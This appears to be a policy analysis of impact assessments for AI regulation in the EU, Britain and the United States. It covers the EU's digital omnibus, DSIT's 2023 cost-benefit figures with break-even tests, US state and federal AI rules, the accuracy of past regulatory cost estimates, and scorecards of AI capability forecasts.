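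Critics disagree about how much the omnibus changed. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that Brussels only bought itself time. The European consumer organisation BEUC argued that the proposals went far beyond targeted changes. In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for a European Parliament committee, Skiotytė distinguishes administrative simplification from "more substantive recalibration of safeguards".

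Some amendments were technical, such as a list of codes for the bodies that check AI products. But under the Commission's toolbox, officials should do an impact assessment when they have a choice between policy options. They had such a choice over the date, which they could have kept, tied to the standards or replaced with a new one. Legislators eventually chose differently from the Commission.

### The Ombudsman's finding

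Six days after the Commission proposed the omnibus, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised it for also skipping the impact assessment and public consultation on three other sets of proposals. These covered farm policy, migrant smuggling and companies' duties to check their supply chains. The Commission had called each of them urgent. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the shortcomings together amounted to maladministration.

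The Commission's rules allow exceptions for urgent proposals but do not define urgency. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) lists grounds for urgency as different as farmers' protests and the political priorities of the Commission's leaders. The Ombudsman warned that if such grounds are accepted, almost anything could count as urgent.

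The European Ombudsman also found that the Commission kept poor records and published evidence late. The Commission gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the supply-chain proposal. It published its supporting analysis for the farm proposal only after the law had passed, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*.

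### The 2026 reform

The Commission responded with a plan to revise its rules, published in April 2026 as *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*. It lists four things that can make a proposal urgent: an actual or expected crisis, the consequences of not acting, a legal deadline, and a political context that requires speed. Officials who skip an impact assessment must publish a shorter analysis within three months of the proposal. It must cover the problem, the chosen measures, the main effects and consistency with climate goals. A call for evidence would be the main form of consultation.

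"Targeted initiatives", which make a law work better without significantly altering its objectives, have a separate, lighter route. For these, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board would recommend improvements instead of issuing the formal opinion it gives on major proposals. The groups that had complained to the Ombudsman feared that impact assessments would also cover fewer effects, including fewer on health and fundamental rights.

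Anjinho closed the cases on 23 June 2026 but still had some concerns. She considered "political context" too vague and doubted that a call for evidence was enough, because people answer it before they see the Commission's preferred option. She was also worried about the three-month deadline, since some urgent laws pass within a few months. She said she would look again once the Commission had finished revising its rules.

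The reform would probably have changed little about the AI omnibus. The bill had a legal deadline, and the Commission could have called it targeted. The Commission's staff paper came out with the proposal and already covered most of what the new rules require. None of the listed requirements would have made officials compare alternative start dates or estimate the harm from delay.

### The case for speed and the case against it

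The best argument for speed is that the Commission had little time. The omnibus took just over eight months to become law, so the Commission had to propose it by about the end of November 2025 to change a date in August 2026. If the Commission had begun a year-long assessment when the standards bodies missed their second deadline, the duties would have started before the assessment ended. Meanwhile, firms would have paid for legal advice and testing that the standards might soon make useless.

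The ban on sexual images took effect less than nine months after the Council requested it. The harm was already visible, and firms lose little by no longer offering systems that generate these images, so a long study would have been a poor reason to leave the practice legal.

But the Commission could have started sooner. The first missed deadline came about seven months before the proposal, which left time to compare the effects of a few dates. Urgency also did not justify much of what the omnibus contained. The literacy duty, for example, had applied since February 2025, so the Commission did not have to decide on it by August 2026.

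The Commission could have put the new dates in a short bill and assessed the rest separately. Companies would have faced two rounds of changes instead of one, a real drawback for firms that want stable rules. But legislators would have had better evidence on the Commission's literacy and registration proposals, which they eventually rejected.

Parliament can also commission the missing analysis. When the Commission provided no impact assessments for the migrant-smuggling proposals, Parliament obtained substitutes. It could do the same for large amendments made during negotiations, which the April reform does not appear to address. Such amendments added the general-purpose duties and the literacy duty to the AI Act.

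## British and American assessments of AI rules

Britain published its assessment of AI rules in March 2023, two years after the European Commission's and four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials calculated that all three options would have costs greater than their benefits, but the government still chose one. In the United States, several of the best-known AI rules never underwent a cost-benefit analysis, because the law requires one only in some circumstances.

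### Three options with negative values

The *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), compares three options with doing nothing. Under option 1, existing regulators could choose whether to apply a set of AI principles, such as fairness and transparency. Option 2 would legally require them to consider the principles and add central staff to monitor risks and coordinate the regulators. Option 3 would create a new AI regulator and copy the requirements in the European Commission's 2021 proposal. Officials valued each option over ten years at a discount rate of 3.5%.

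| £ million over ten years | Costs | Priced benefits | Net present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1: voluntary principles | 203.4 | 35.9 | −167.6 |
| Option 2: duty on regulators | 387.0 | 35.9 | −351.1 |
| Option 3: new regulator, EU-style rules | 7,566.7 | 56.7 | −7,510.1 |

Doing nothing has a value of zero by definition, which is higher than the value of any of the three options. DSIT still preferred option 2 because it expected benefits it had not priced. If officials were consistent, they must have thought option 2's unpriced benefits were worth more than £351 million over ten years, and at least £184 million more than those of option 1. They must also have thought the extra protection from option 3 was worth less than £7.2 billion. Readers could have debated these limits if officials had written them down.

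### Where the £7.5 billion comes from

Compliance makes up 88% of the cost of option 3. British officials took most of their figures from the study behind the Commission's assessment, but counted more of the work involved in compliance. They estimated that compliance would cost £36,981 for a high-risk system and £3,305 for any other system that interacts with people, such as a chatbot. They assumed that 8.1% of firms supplied high-risk systems and 39% supplied the others.

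The British estimate of the compliance cost for a high-risk system is about six times the Commission's. The Commission left out work that developers would do anyway or users would pay for. Using its figure would reduce the loss from option 3 from £7.5 billion to about £3.6 billion. DSIT calculated that the loss would grow to £21.9 billion if a third of firms supplied high-risk systems, as a survey of European start-ups suggested.

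Most of the cost would fall on firms whose main business is not AI. In the calculation for 2023, 3,388 AI companies pay a total of £49 million, while firms that have adopted AI pay £513 million. DSIT assumed that 40% of the 573,000 adopters would have to comply, and that each would pay half as much per system as an AI company. If they paid a quarter as much as an AI company, rather than half, the total for the year would fall by 46%.

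DSIT's list of assumptions marks four of the inputs to compliance costs "No evidence to support this estimate". These inputs are how many AI companies would change what they do, how many adopters would do so, how much less the adopters would pay, and how the cost of following British principles compares with the cost of obeying EU rules. Officials estimated that following the British principles would cost a tenth as much as obeying the EU rules. If it cost a fifth as much, the loss from option 2 would rise from £351 million to £553 million.

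Under option 2, DSIT expected 61 existing regulators, with an average of 300 staff each, to grow by 0.3%, which is less than one extra person per regulator. Adding 50 central staff brings the total to about 105 people and £12.2 million a year. One extra person might be enough for a regulator that rarely deals with AI, but is unlikely to be enough for one that oversees hospitals or banks. A low staffing estimate reduces the option's apparent cost, but it also makes the unpriced benefits harder to believe.

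### A benefit of £2.7 million a year

The only benefit that officials priced was extra demand. If regulation made people trust AI more, they would buy more of it, and AI companies would make more profit. For options 1 and 2, the main calculation for 2023 is

0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million

Experts estimated that regulation would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Officials counted 40% of this increase, because only two of the five kinds of risk that worry shoppers seemed relevant to AI rules. They multiplied the result by 0.12, the effect of perceived risk on people's intention to buy in research on online shopping, and then by the AI industry's revenue and profit margin. A similar calculation for data sharing adds £0.1 million.

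The formula treats a rise of 0.0024 points in the intention to buy as a 0.24% rise in sales, although points on a questionnaire do not convert into sales in this way. DSIT's sensitivity test gives option 2 a ten-year benefit of between £4 million and £122 million, and even the highest value leaves a loss of £265 million.

Avoiding harm was a main reason for regulating, but officials did not put a monetary value on it. They rated the harm avoided as "low" for option 1, "medium" for option 2 and "high" for option 3. Frontier Economics, the consultancy that did supporting research for DSIT, concluded that nobody could yet quantify this benefit. Its *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) warns readers not to draw conclusions from the quantitative results alone.

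DSIT and the consultants Frontier Economics also disagree about which part of regulation costs most. Frontier Economics expected bans on particular AI systems to reduce the value of the AI market far more than any other measure, but bans account for only 6% of the cost of option 3 in DSIT's totals. Much of the difference comes from what each measured. DSIT assumed that 110 firms with average revenue of £3.4 million would close, and counted only their lost profit of £37 million a year, a tenth of their lost revenue. DSIT's total also includes costs to firms outside the AI industry.

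One example shows how much the missing benefits could matter. A 2018 study put the cost of workplace discrimination in Britain at £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of that and regulation prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be roughly £100 million. DSIT included this example but left it out of the totals, partly because it could not tell what period the £127 billion covered. If the benefit were £100 million every year, it would be worth about £830 million over the decade, and option 2 would show a gain of £480 million. The 1% and 10% are guesses, as are many of the cost figures.

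DSIT also discussed the danger that a future AI as capable as people could cause human extinction, and called it prudent to build the capacity to regulate such risks. It did not assign this danger a probability or a value. The table of benefits groups extinction with biased hiring software and addictive video feeds in a single row, "Reduced AI risks and harms".

### A break-even test for the British options

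The break-even formula can partly fill this gap. The table spreads each option's net loss over ten equal yearly payments, then divides each yearly payment by the size of a possible catastrophe. The result is the number of percentage points by which the option would have to lower the yearly chance of that catastrophe to pay for itself.

| Option | Net cost per year | £10 billion loss | £100 billion loss | £1 trillion loss |
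|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 million | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 2 | £42 million | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 3 | £903 million | 9.0 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Option 3 would therefore be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of a £100 billion loss by at least about 0.9 percentage points. DSIT's method of spreading costs gives £872 million a year, which barely changes this threshold. If the chance without the rule is 5% a year, option 3 would need to remove just under a fifth of the risk. If the chance is 1%, it would need to remove about nine tenths, and if it is 0.5%, the option cannot pay for itself on this basis.

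For someone who already favours option 2, option 3 is worth its additional £861 million a year if it lowers the yearly chance of a £100 billion loss by at least 0.86 percentage points more than option 2 would.

There is good reason to doubt that option 3 could prevent a catastrophe, because the European draft it copied had no duties aimed at the most capable models. Checks on exam-grading software, for example, would do little to prevent a catastrophic cyberattack. The case for option 3 therefore has to rest mostly on ordinary harms, and it would need to prevent about £13 of harm a year for each person in Britain. A law covering hiring, credit and medical devices might do that, but only if a large part of the £903 million were well spent.

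DSIT used uncertainty to argue for the lighter option. When it tested different assumptions about how many firms and systems the rules would affect, the loss from option 3 ranged from £4.4 billion to £21.9 billion, and officials concluded that they should start with small steps and learn. That reasoning resembles option value theory, but it accounts only for the costs of acting too early. None of the tests varied the harm that Britain would suffer while it waited.

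### What changed after March 2023

DSIT measured AI's growth by how much British businesses spend on it, including the wages of staff who work with it. It expected this spending to rise from £62.8 billion in 2020 to £387 billion in 2040, an average of 9.5% a year, with faster growth in the early years. At 9.5% a year, spending doubles in under eight years, whereas METR's measure of AI capability has been doubling about every four months. The spending forecast could still be right, but officials made no separate assumption about what AI would be able to do, so they assessed every option against the same kinds of harm in year ten as in year one.

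For its European baseline, DSIT assumed that the EU would adopt its law as drafted in April 2021, because later versions had received less analysis. It argued that the draft could not deal with systems like ChatGPT and was by then "very hard to change". Nine months later, in December 2023, the EU's negotiators added the duties for general-purpose models. DSIT had listed changes to the EU text among the risks to its analysis but misjudged how likely they were.

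DSIT also relied on Parliament to act quickly. Officials accepted that a new danger might appear before any law covered it, but considered the delay acceptable because Parliament was "by international standards, fast and reliable". The case for option 2 depended most on this assumption, because the option gave nobody new powers over AI companies and starting with light rules was safe only if Britain could tighten them in time.

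In June 2023, the Royal Statistical Society noted in its *RSS Response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology White Paper* (2023) that other developments had already outpaced parts of the plan, but it still thought the policy was broadly heading in the right direction.

It is unclear how closely anyone outside DSIT checked the numbers. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body, reviews British impact assessments. The cover sheet of DSIT's assessment has the committee's reference number, but the space for its opinion is blank.

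### British policy since the assessment

The UK government confirmed its approach in February 2024 and gave regulators £10 million to build up their AI skills, according to Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities* (2024). The £10 million would cover less than a year of DSIT's estimated spending on option 2, or more than two years on option 1. The government's formal response to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, includes an annex on the evidence for the impact assessment. DSIT had promised a final assessment with better estimates, but none seems to have followed.

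The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised legislation for the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of these frontier models. The report lists ten gaps, including that the government has no legal right to examine models, no power to halt their release and no system of mandatory incident reports. AISI relies on developers' voluntary cooperation to test models, so it has no guarantee of access before release.

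The top item on the committee's list is the lack of any official definition of acceptable harm or of a risk threshold. Officials need the same information for a break-even test, which requires them to know how large a loss to consider and how likely the government believes it is. Until ministers supply this information, a new assessment would probably lack it too.

UK ministers were still undecided about AI rules in autumn 2026. In Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), a government spokesperson warned against assuming that existing rules would always be enough. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

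In October the government tried a narrower route, tabling an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that ministers had introduced the clause at the last stage for substantive amendments, leaving Parliament about a day to examine it. An impact assessment made when the bill was introduced could not have covered this clause. It was the part of the bill that mattered most for advanced AI and, like the EU's general-purpose duties, it came in a late amendment.

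The main argument against a British law is now that it could reduce access to foreign models, an effect that DSIT's 2023 totals do not include. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in December that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

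Britain had no AI law, so the 7% cannot be the effect of one. The difference of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a better starting point for estimating what such a law might add, although the two markets differ in other ways. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts the potential gain from AI at up to £38 billion of extra output a year. Losing 5% of that through reduced access would cost up to £1.9 billion, twice the yearly cost of option 3. An assessment written today would therefore need to estimate the effects of lost access as well as avoided harm, and either could outweigh everything that DSIT priced.

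### When American law requires a comparison

In the United States, the need for an assessment depends mainly on who makes the rule.

| Who makes the rule | What the law requires | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Congress or a state legislature | Usually an estimate of the effect on public budgets | Colorado's AI Act |
| A federal agency | A cost-benefit analysis if the rule's yearly effect is at least $100 million | Export rules for AI chips |
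| A California state agency | An economic assessment if the yearly impact exceeds $50 million | Rules on automated decisions |
| A New York City agency | A certificate that the rule minimises compliance costs | Rules on hiring tools |

The federal requirement comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. Agencies send significant draft rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which checks the analysis against Circular A-4. Independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission were exempt from this review until President Trump extended it to them in February 2025.

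A few statutes themselves require agencies to weigh a rule's benefits against its costs. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, must find that a safety rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs. A future AI law could include a similar test, which courts would then enforce.

Legislators have no such duty. Congress can pass a law on AI with only an estimate of its effects on the budget and the largest costs it imposes on companies and states. State legislatures often have only the budget estimate. Because American AI regulation has come mostly from states, many of its most important choices do not require a cost-benefit analysis.

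### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy agency was an exception, because it was writing regulations under an existing statute. Its rules cover businesses that use automated systems to make significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. The same package of rules also requires cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments.

The agency published its first economic assessment in 2024. It estimated that the whole package would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year, including about $835 million for the rules on automated decisions. In May 2025 its staff revised these figures to about $1.2 billion and $143 million.

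The estimate for automated decisions fell by 83% mainly because the agency had narrowed the rules. The revised draft no longer covers systems that only help a person to decide, but still covers those that replace human judgement or come close to it. The agency also dropped duties on some uses in advertising and AI training. California approved the final rules in September 2025, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

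The assessment may well have influenced the outcome, since business groups cited the first estimate in their campaign against the draft. It included little to weigh against the costs, because the benefits the agency expressed in dollars came mainly from reduced cybercrime, which has more to do with the audits. Narrowing the rules cut costs by $692 million, but this was an improvement only if the protection lost in that year was worth less than that, and nobody estimated its value.

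### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was the first American law to regulate automated hiring tools, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). An employer that uses such a tool must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

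The rules implementing Local Law 144 needed only a certificate on compliance costs, not an estimate of how much discrimination the audits would prevent. But the law is one of the few AI rules whose effects researchers have measured. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants.

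The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with a worrying audit result can therefore decide that it was never covered. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt firm from one that is ignoring the law.

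For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the new audit business. They found that the law's definitions were unclear and that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed from the companies that sell the tools.

New York's State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

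Assessments that use the Standard Cost Model assume full compliance, as DSIT did for option 3. If all 391 employers had been covered, that assumption would have overstated the number of published audits almost 22-fold. It would have overstated the costs by a similar factor, and the benefits too. A rule can therefore cost much less than forecast because few of those it covers comply.

### Colorado's law and the export rule

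Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislative staff's fiscal note covers the state's own budget but not the costs to companies or the value of reducing discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026.

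That dispute was partly about who should be liable when a system discriminates, so a cost-benefit analysis would not have settled it. But legislators could have used one to estimate how much five months of delay would save companies and harm job applicants. They chose a new date without that information, as happened with the EU's Digital Omnibus.

The federal government's "AI diffusion" rule lasted even less time. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It divided countries into three groups, limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy, and restricted exports of the most powerful closed models. Companies had to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it argued would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries.

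The department does not appear to have published a monetary estimate of the sales American companies would lose or the security the country would gain. Executive Order 12866 exempts many rules on foreign affairs, but not those on exports of civilian goods, so the usual White House review could apply. However, the export-control statute exempts such rules from the normal public comment requirements and the usual form of court review. A new government with different aims might still have dropped the rule if the department had published an analysis, but it would have had to say which estimates it rejected.

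### Could a weak analysis sink an AI rule in court?

Executive Order 12866 creates no rights that courts can enforce, so nobody can sue an agency for breaking it. Companies can still challenge the analysis under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious". Judges ask whether the agency considered the important issues and gave a reason for each disputed choice, such as its discount rate, but not usually whether they would have made the same choice.

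Companies and states challenge most major rules, and about 30% of challenged rules fail. By one count, the first Trump administration lost about 90% of its cases. Most of these disputes concern procedure or the agency's legal powers, and few depend on the substance of a cost-benefit analysis.

In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on how shareholders nominate directors because the commission had assessed the rule's economic effects badly. The commission was more vulnerable because a statute required it to consider those effects. In 2012 the same court upheld another agency rule, but said that a court can strike down a rule if the agency relied on a seriously flawed cost-benefit analysis.

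An assessment that leaves out a benefit can be as open to legal challenge as one that miscounts a cost. In 2008 another appeals court rejected fuel-economy standards for light trucks because the government had given no value to lower carbon emissions. The government had argued that estimates varied too widely, but the judges replied that the value, though uncertain, was not zero. By that reasoning, people who wanted stricter AI rules could have challenged an American version of DSIT's totals.

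An agency regulating frontier AI would benefit from the deference American courts give to scientific predictions. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld the nuclear regulator's decision to assume that buried waste would release no radiation, and held that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Sunstein has suggested that even a $600 million rule to prevent financial crises could survive a court challenge without a figure for its benefits, provided the agency explained why it could not calculate one. An agency could defend a frontier AI rule with the same argument.

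The safest approach is probably a break-even analysis with written reasons for believing the risk exceeds the threshold. A precise estimate of the chance of catastrophe would look more impressive but would be easier for opponents to challenge.

A US court could strike down a frontier AI rule because its analysis was weak, but a lack of legal authority is the greater danger. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency that stretched an old trade or product safety law to cover AI training could now lose in court even if its figures were good. A new statute that clearly granted the power would remove most of that risk.

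Many rules also meet obstacles before they reach a court. Agencies withdraw about 6% of the rules they send to OIRA, though seldom because of the economic analysis alone. An executive order of January 2025 requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and limits the total cost of new rules. These limits do not count benefits, so an AI rule could exceed them even if its benefits were much larger than its costs.

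### Outdated, incomplete or never written

An assessment that was wrong from the beginning has a different problem from one that events overtook.

| Rule | Main weakness | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| British framework, 2023 | No value for avoided harm, and a baseline that lasted nine months | Incomplete, then aged badly |
| California's automated-decision rules | Costs without matching benefits | Incomplete, but updated when the rules changed |
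| Local Law 144 | No estimate of discrimination prevented | No cost-benefit analysis |
| Colorado's AI Act | Effects on the state budget only | No cost-benefit analysis |
| AI diffusion rule | No public estimate in money, as far as is known | Apparently never written |
| Frontier-model laws | No comparison of safety with cost, as far as is known | Apparently never written |

The last row covers laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. Because legislatures passed these laws, the duties placed on agencies did not apply.

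A useful assessment of California's law would not have been difficult, because the law defines the losses it is meant to prevent. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Suppose that ten developers each spend $5 million a year on compliance. The law pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by 5 percentage points, or of a $100 billion loss by 0.05 points. A publication duty is unlikely to achieve a 5-point reduction, so on these figures the law is worth its cost only if it helps to prevent disasters far larger than $1 billion.

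## How forecasts of regulatory costs and AI capabilities have fared

Few regulatory duties on AI have applied long enough for anyone to compare their estimated cost with what firms spent. Researchers have made this comparison for older rules on pollution, workplace safety and cars, and forecasters have begun to score predictions about AI. An impact assessment of an AI rule contains both cost estimates and predictions about AI, so both track records help readers judge how far to trust it.

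### Regulators' cost estimates

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost estimates with outcomes for 28 rules, most of them American. Regulators had overestimated the total direct cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

The working-paper version, by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), covers 25 rules. In it, an estimate counted as accurate if the later figure fell within the estimate's stated range or, where the regulator had given a single number, within 25% of that number.

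The bias largely disappears for unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) underestimated unit costs (P in the Standard Cost Model) about as often as they overestimated them, but they tended to overestimate quantities (Q). For example, OSHA overestimated how much asbestos workers breathed. It also expected coke-oven operators to comply with a 1976 standard that many did not fully meet. When compliance is poor, as with New York City's Local Law 144, the costs and benefits to society are both lower than forecast.

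New technology explains many of the other overestimates. Regulators usually price equipment that already exists, partly because some laws require them to name a method that works. Within a year of OSHA's rule on vinyl chloride, a firm was selling a much cheaper process for cutting workers' exposure, and direct costs came to 20–25% of the forecast. In another case, officials expected a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers found ways around the problem and destroyed three.

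Harrington and colleagues also attribute overestimates to the way agencies work. An agency may soften a rule at the last moment without recalculating its cost, or publish a maximum cost because it expects a court challenge. Companies complain about estimates that are too low but have no reason to correct those that are too high.

### Benefits were worse

OMB's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) applied the same 25% standard to 47 federal rules from 1975 to 1996, and included benefits.

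| Estimate | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 16 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Benefits | 19 | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Ratio of benefits to costs | 22 | 11 | 14 | 0 |

For the ratios, OMB assumed that any figure nobody had checked was accurate. Twelve of the 18 accurate benefit estimates are for pesticide bans, where the expected benefit was only that farmers would stop using the pesticide. Excluding those leaves six accurate estimates and 19 that were too high.

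The size of the error is known for 14 of the 16 cost overestimates. It ranges from a factor of 1.3 to 24, with a median of about two. The three largest errors, each a factor of ten or more, concern pesticide bans on single crops, where the sums of money were small. The largest of the five underestimates of known size is a factor of two.

Some of these verdicts depend on who is judging. The EPA expected its ban on the weedkiller dinoseb to cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year. It then granted an exemption that let them use another weedkiller, paraquat, and they saved about $400,000 a year. Harrington and colleagues judged the rule as farmers experienced it and classed the cost as overestimated. OMB, which judged the rule as the EPA had written it, classed the cost as underestimated, partly because the EPA had needed to grant the exemption at all.

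Later reviews have not settled the matter. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Resources for the Future checked the benefit estimates for another 22 rules or requirements and found that ten were too high, six were accurate and six were too low. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers studies of 13 significant EPA rules. Most of those studies examine how firms complied, and only some provide any information on unit costs.

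### Rules that nobody re-examines

OMB's 47 rules are not a random sample, and they make up less than a tenth of the major rules issued in that period. Thirteen are pesticide decisions that one researcher happened to study. Agencies have little reason to review their past rules, since a review takes staff time and may embarrass them.

This selection can bias the results in either direction. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 paper used market incentives such as tradable pollution permits. Such rules made up a tiny fraction of regulation at the time, but economists like to study them and permit prices are easy to observe. Regulators overestimated the cost of seven of the eight, so the sample probably exaggerates how often overestimates occur.

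The decision to adopt a rule has the opposite effect, because costs that were overestimated by enough to stop a rule never enter the record. Suppose ten proposed rules would each bring €100 million in benefits and cost €90 million, but analysts estimate the cost at €60 million for five of them and €120 million for the other five. A government that follows the estimates adopts only the first five. Anyone who later checks the adopted rules will find five underestimates, although the analysts erred equally in both directions.

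### The EU's data protection law

The GDPR resembles AI regulation more than a pesticide ban does. In its 2012 impact assessment, the European Commission predicted that replacing separate national laws with a single law would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year in administrative costs. But many small and medium-sized firms spent more than €10,000 on compliance in the first year, according to a survey the Commission later cited for the AI Act. If 230,000 firms, roughly 1% of the EU's small and medium-sized firms, spent €10,000 each, the total would equal one year's predicted saving.

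The two figures are not strictly comparable because the saving was supposed to recur every year and covered only paperwork, whereas much of the first-year spending paid for new systems. The Commission does not appear to have repeated its 2012 calculation, so the forecast cannot be judged by the 25% standard. Still, most firms noticed an expense rather than the saving that the assessment had emphasised.

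Some of the GDPR's costs were indirect. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that the law drove about a third of available apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. The American retrospective studies leave out such costs. Harrington and colleagues cite models of the whole US economy in which the long-run cost of environmental regulation is 30–50% higher than direct spending. Indirect costs of that size would offset a modest overestimate of the direct costs.

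### Forecasts of AI that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Several come from a panel he joined in August 2025. The panel also polls AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
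|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
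| Superforecasters: yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, expected a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030. Models came within three points of that score more than three years early. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

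Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster pace did not last. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test is a doubling, so the equivalent step for a model at 10% is to 20%, not to 12% as one would naturally guess.

He was right, as were most forecasters, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

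### Forecasts that were too fast, or about right

Other scorecards are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, many of them early in AI careers and expecting rapid progress. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also nearly right on a test of machine-learning research, but were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven points too high on a software test. They expected AI companies to earn about half the revenue they actually earned.

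The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because of when the survey took place. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the record from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

The same people forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Three independent events with those odds would all happen about 12% of the time, so this is only limited evidence that the forecasts were too low.

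The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, overestimated the pace of AI progress that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Revenue, however, slightly exceeded the forecast.

A tally of famous predictions makes optimists look even worse. Of the five predictions that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled by August 2026, four failed because progress was slower than predicted, including one that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But the site selects the "loudest" predictions, and people rarely attract attention by predicting slow progress. The choice of which forecasts to score affects the results as much as the choice of which rules to re-examine.

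### A forecast that lasted three months

The AI Futures Project revises its forecast dates every few months. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

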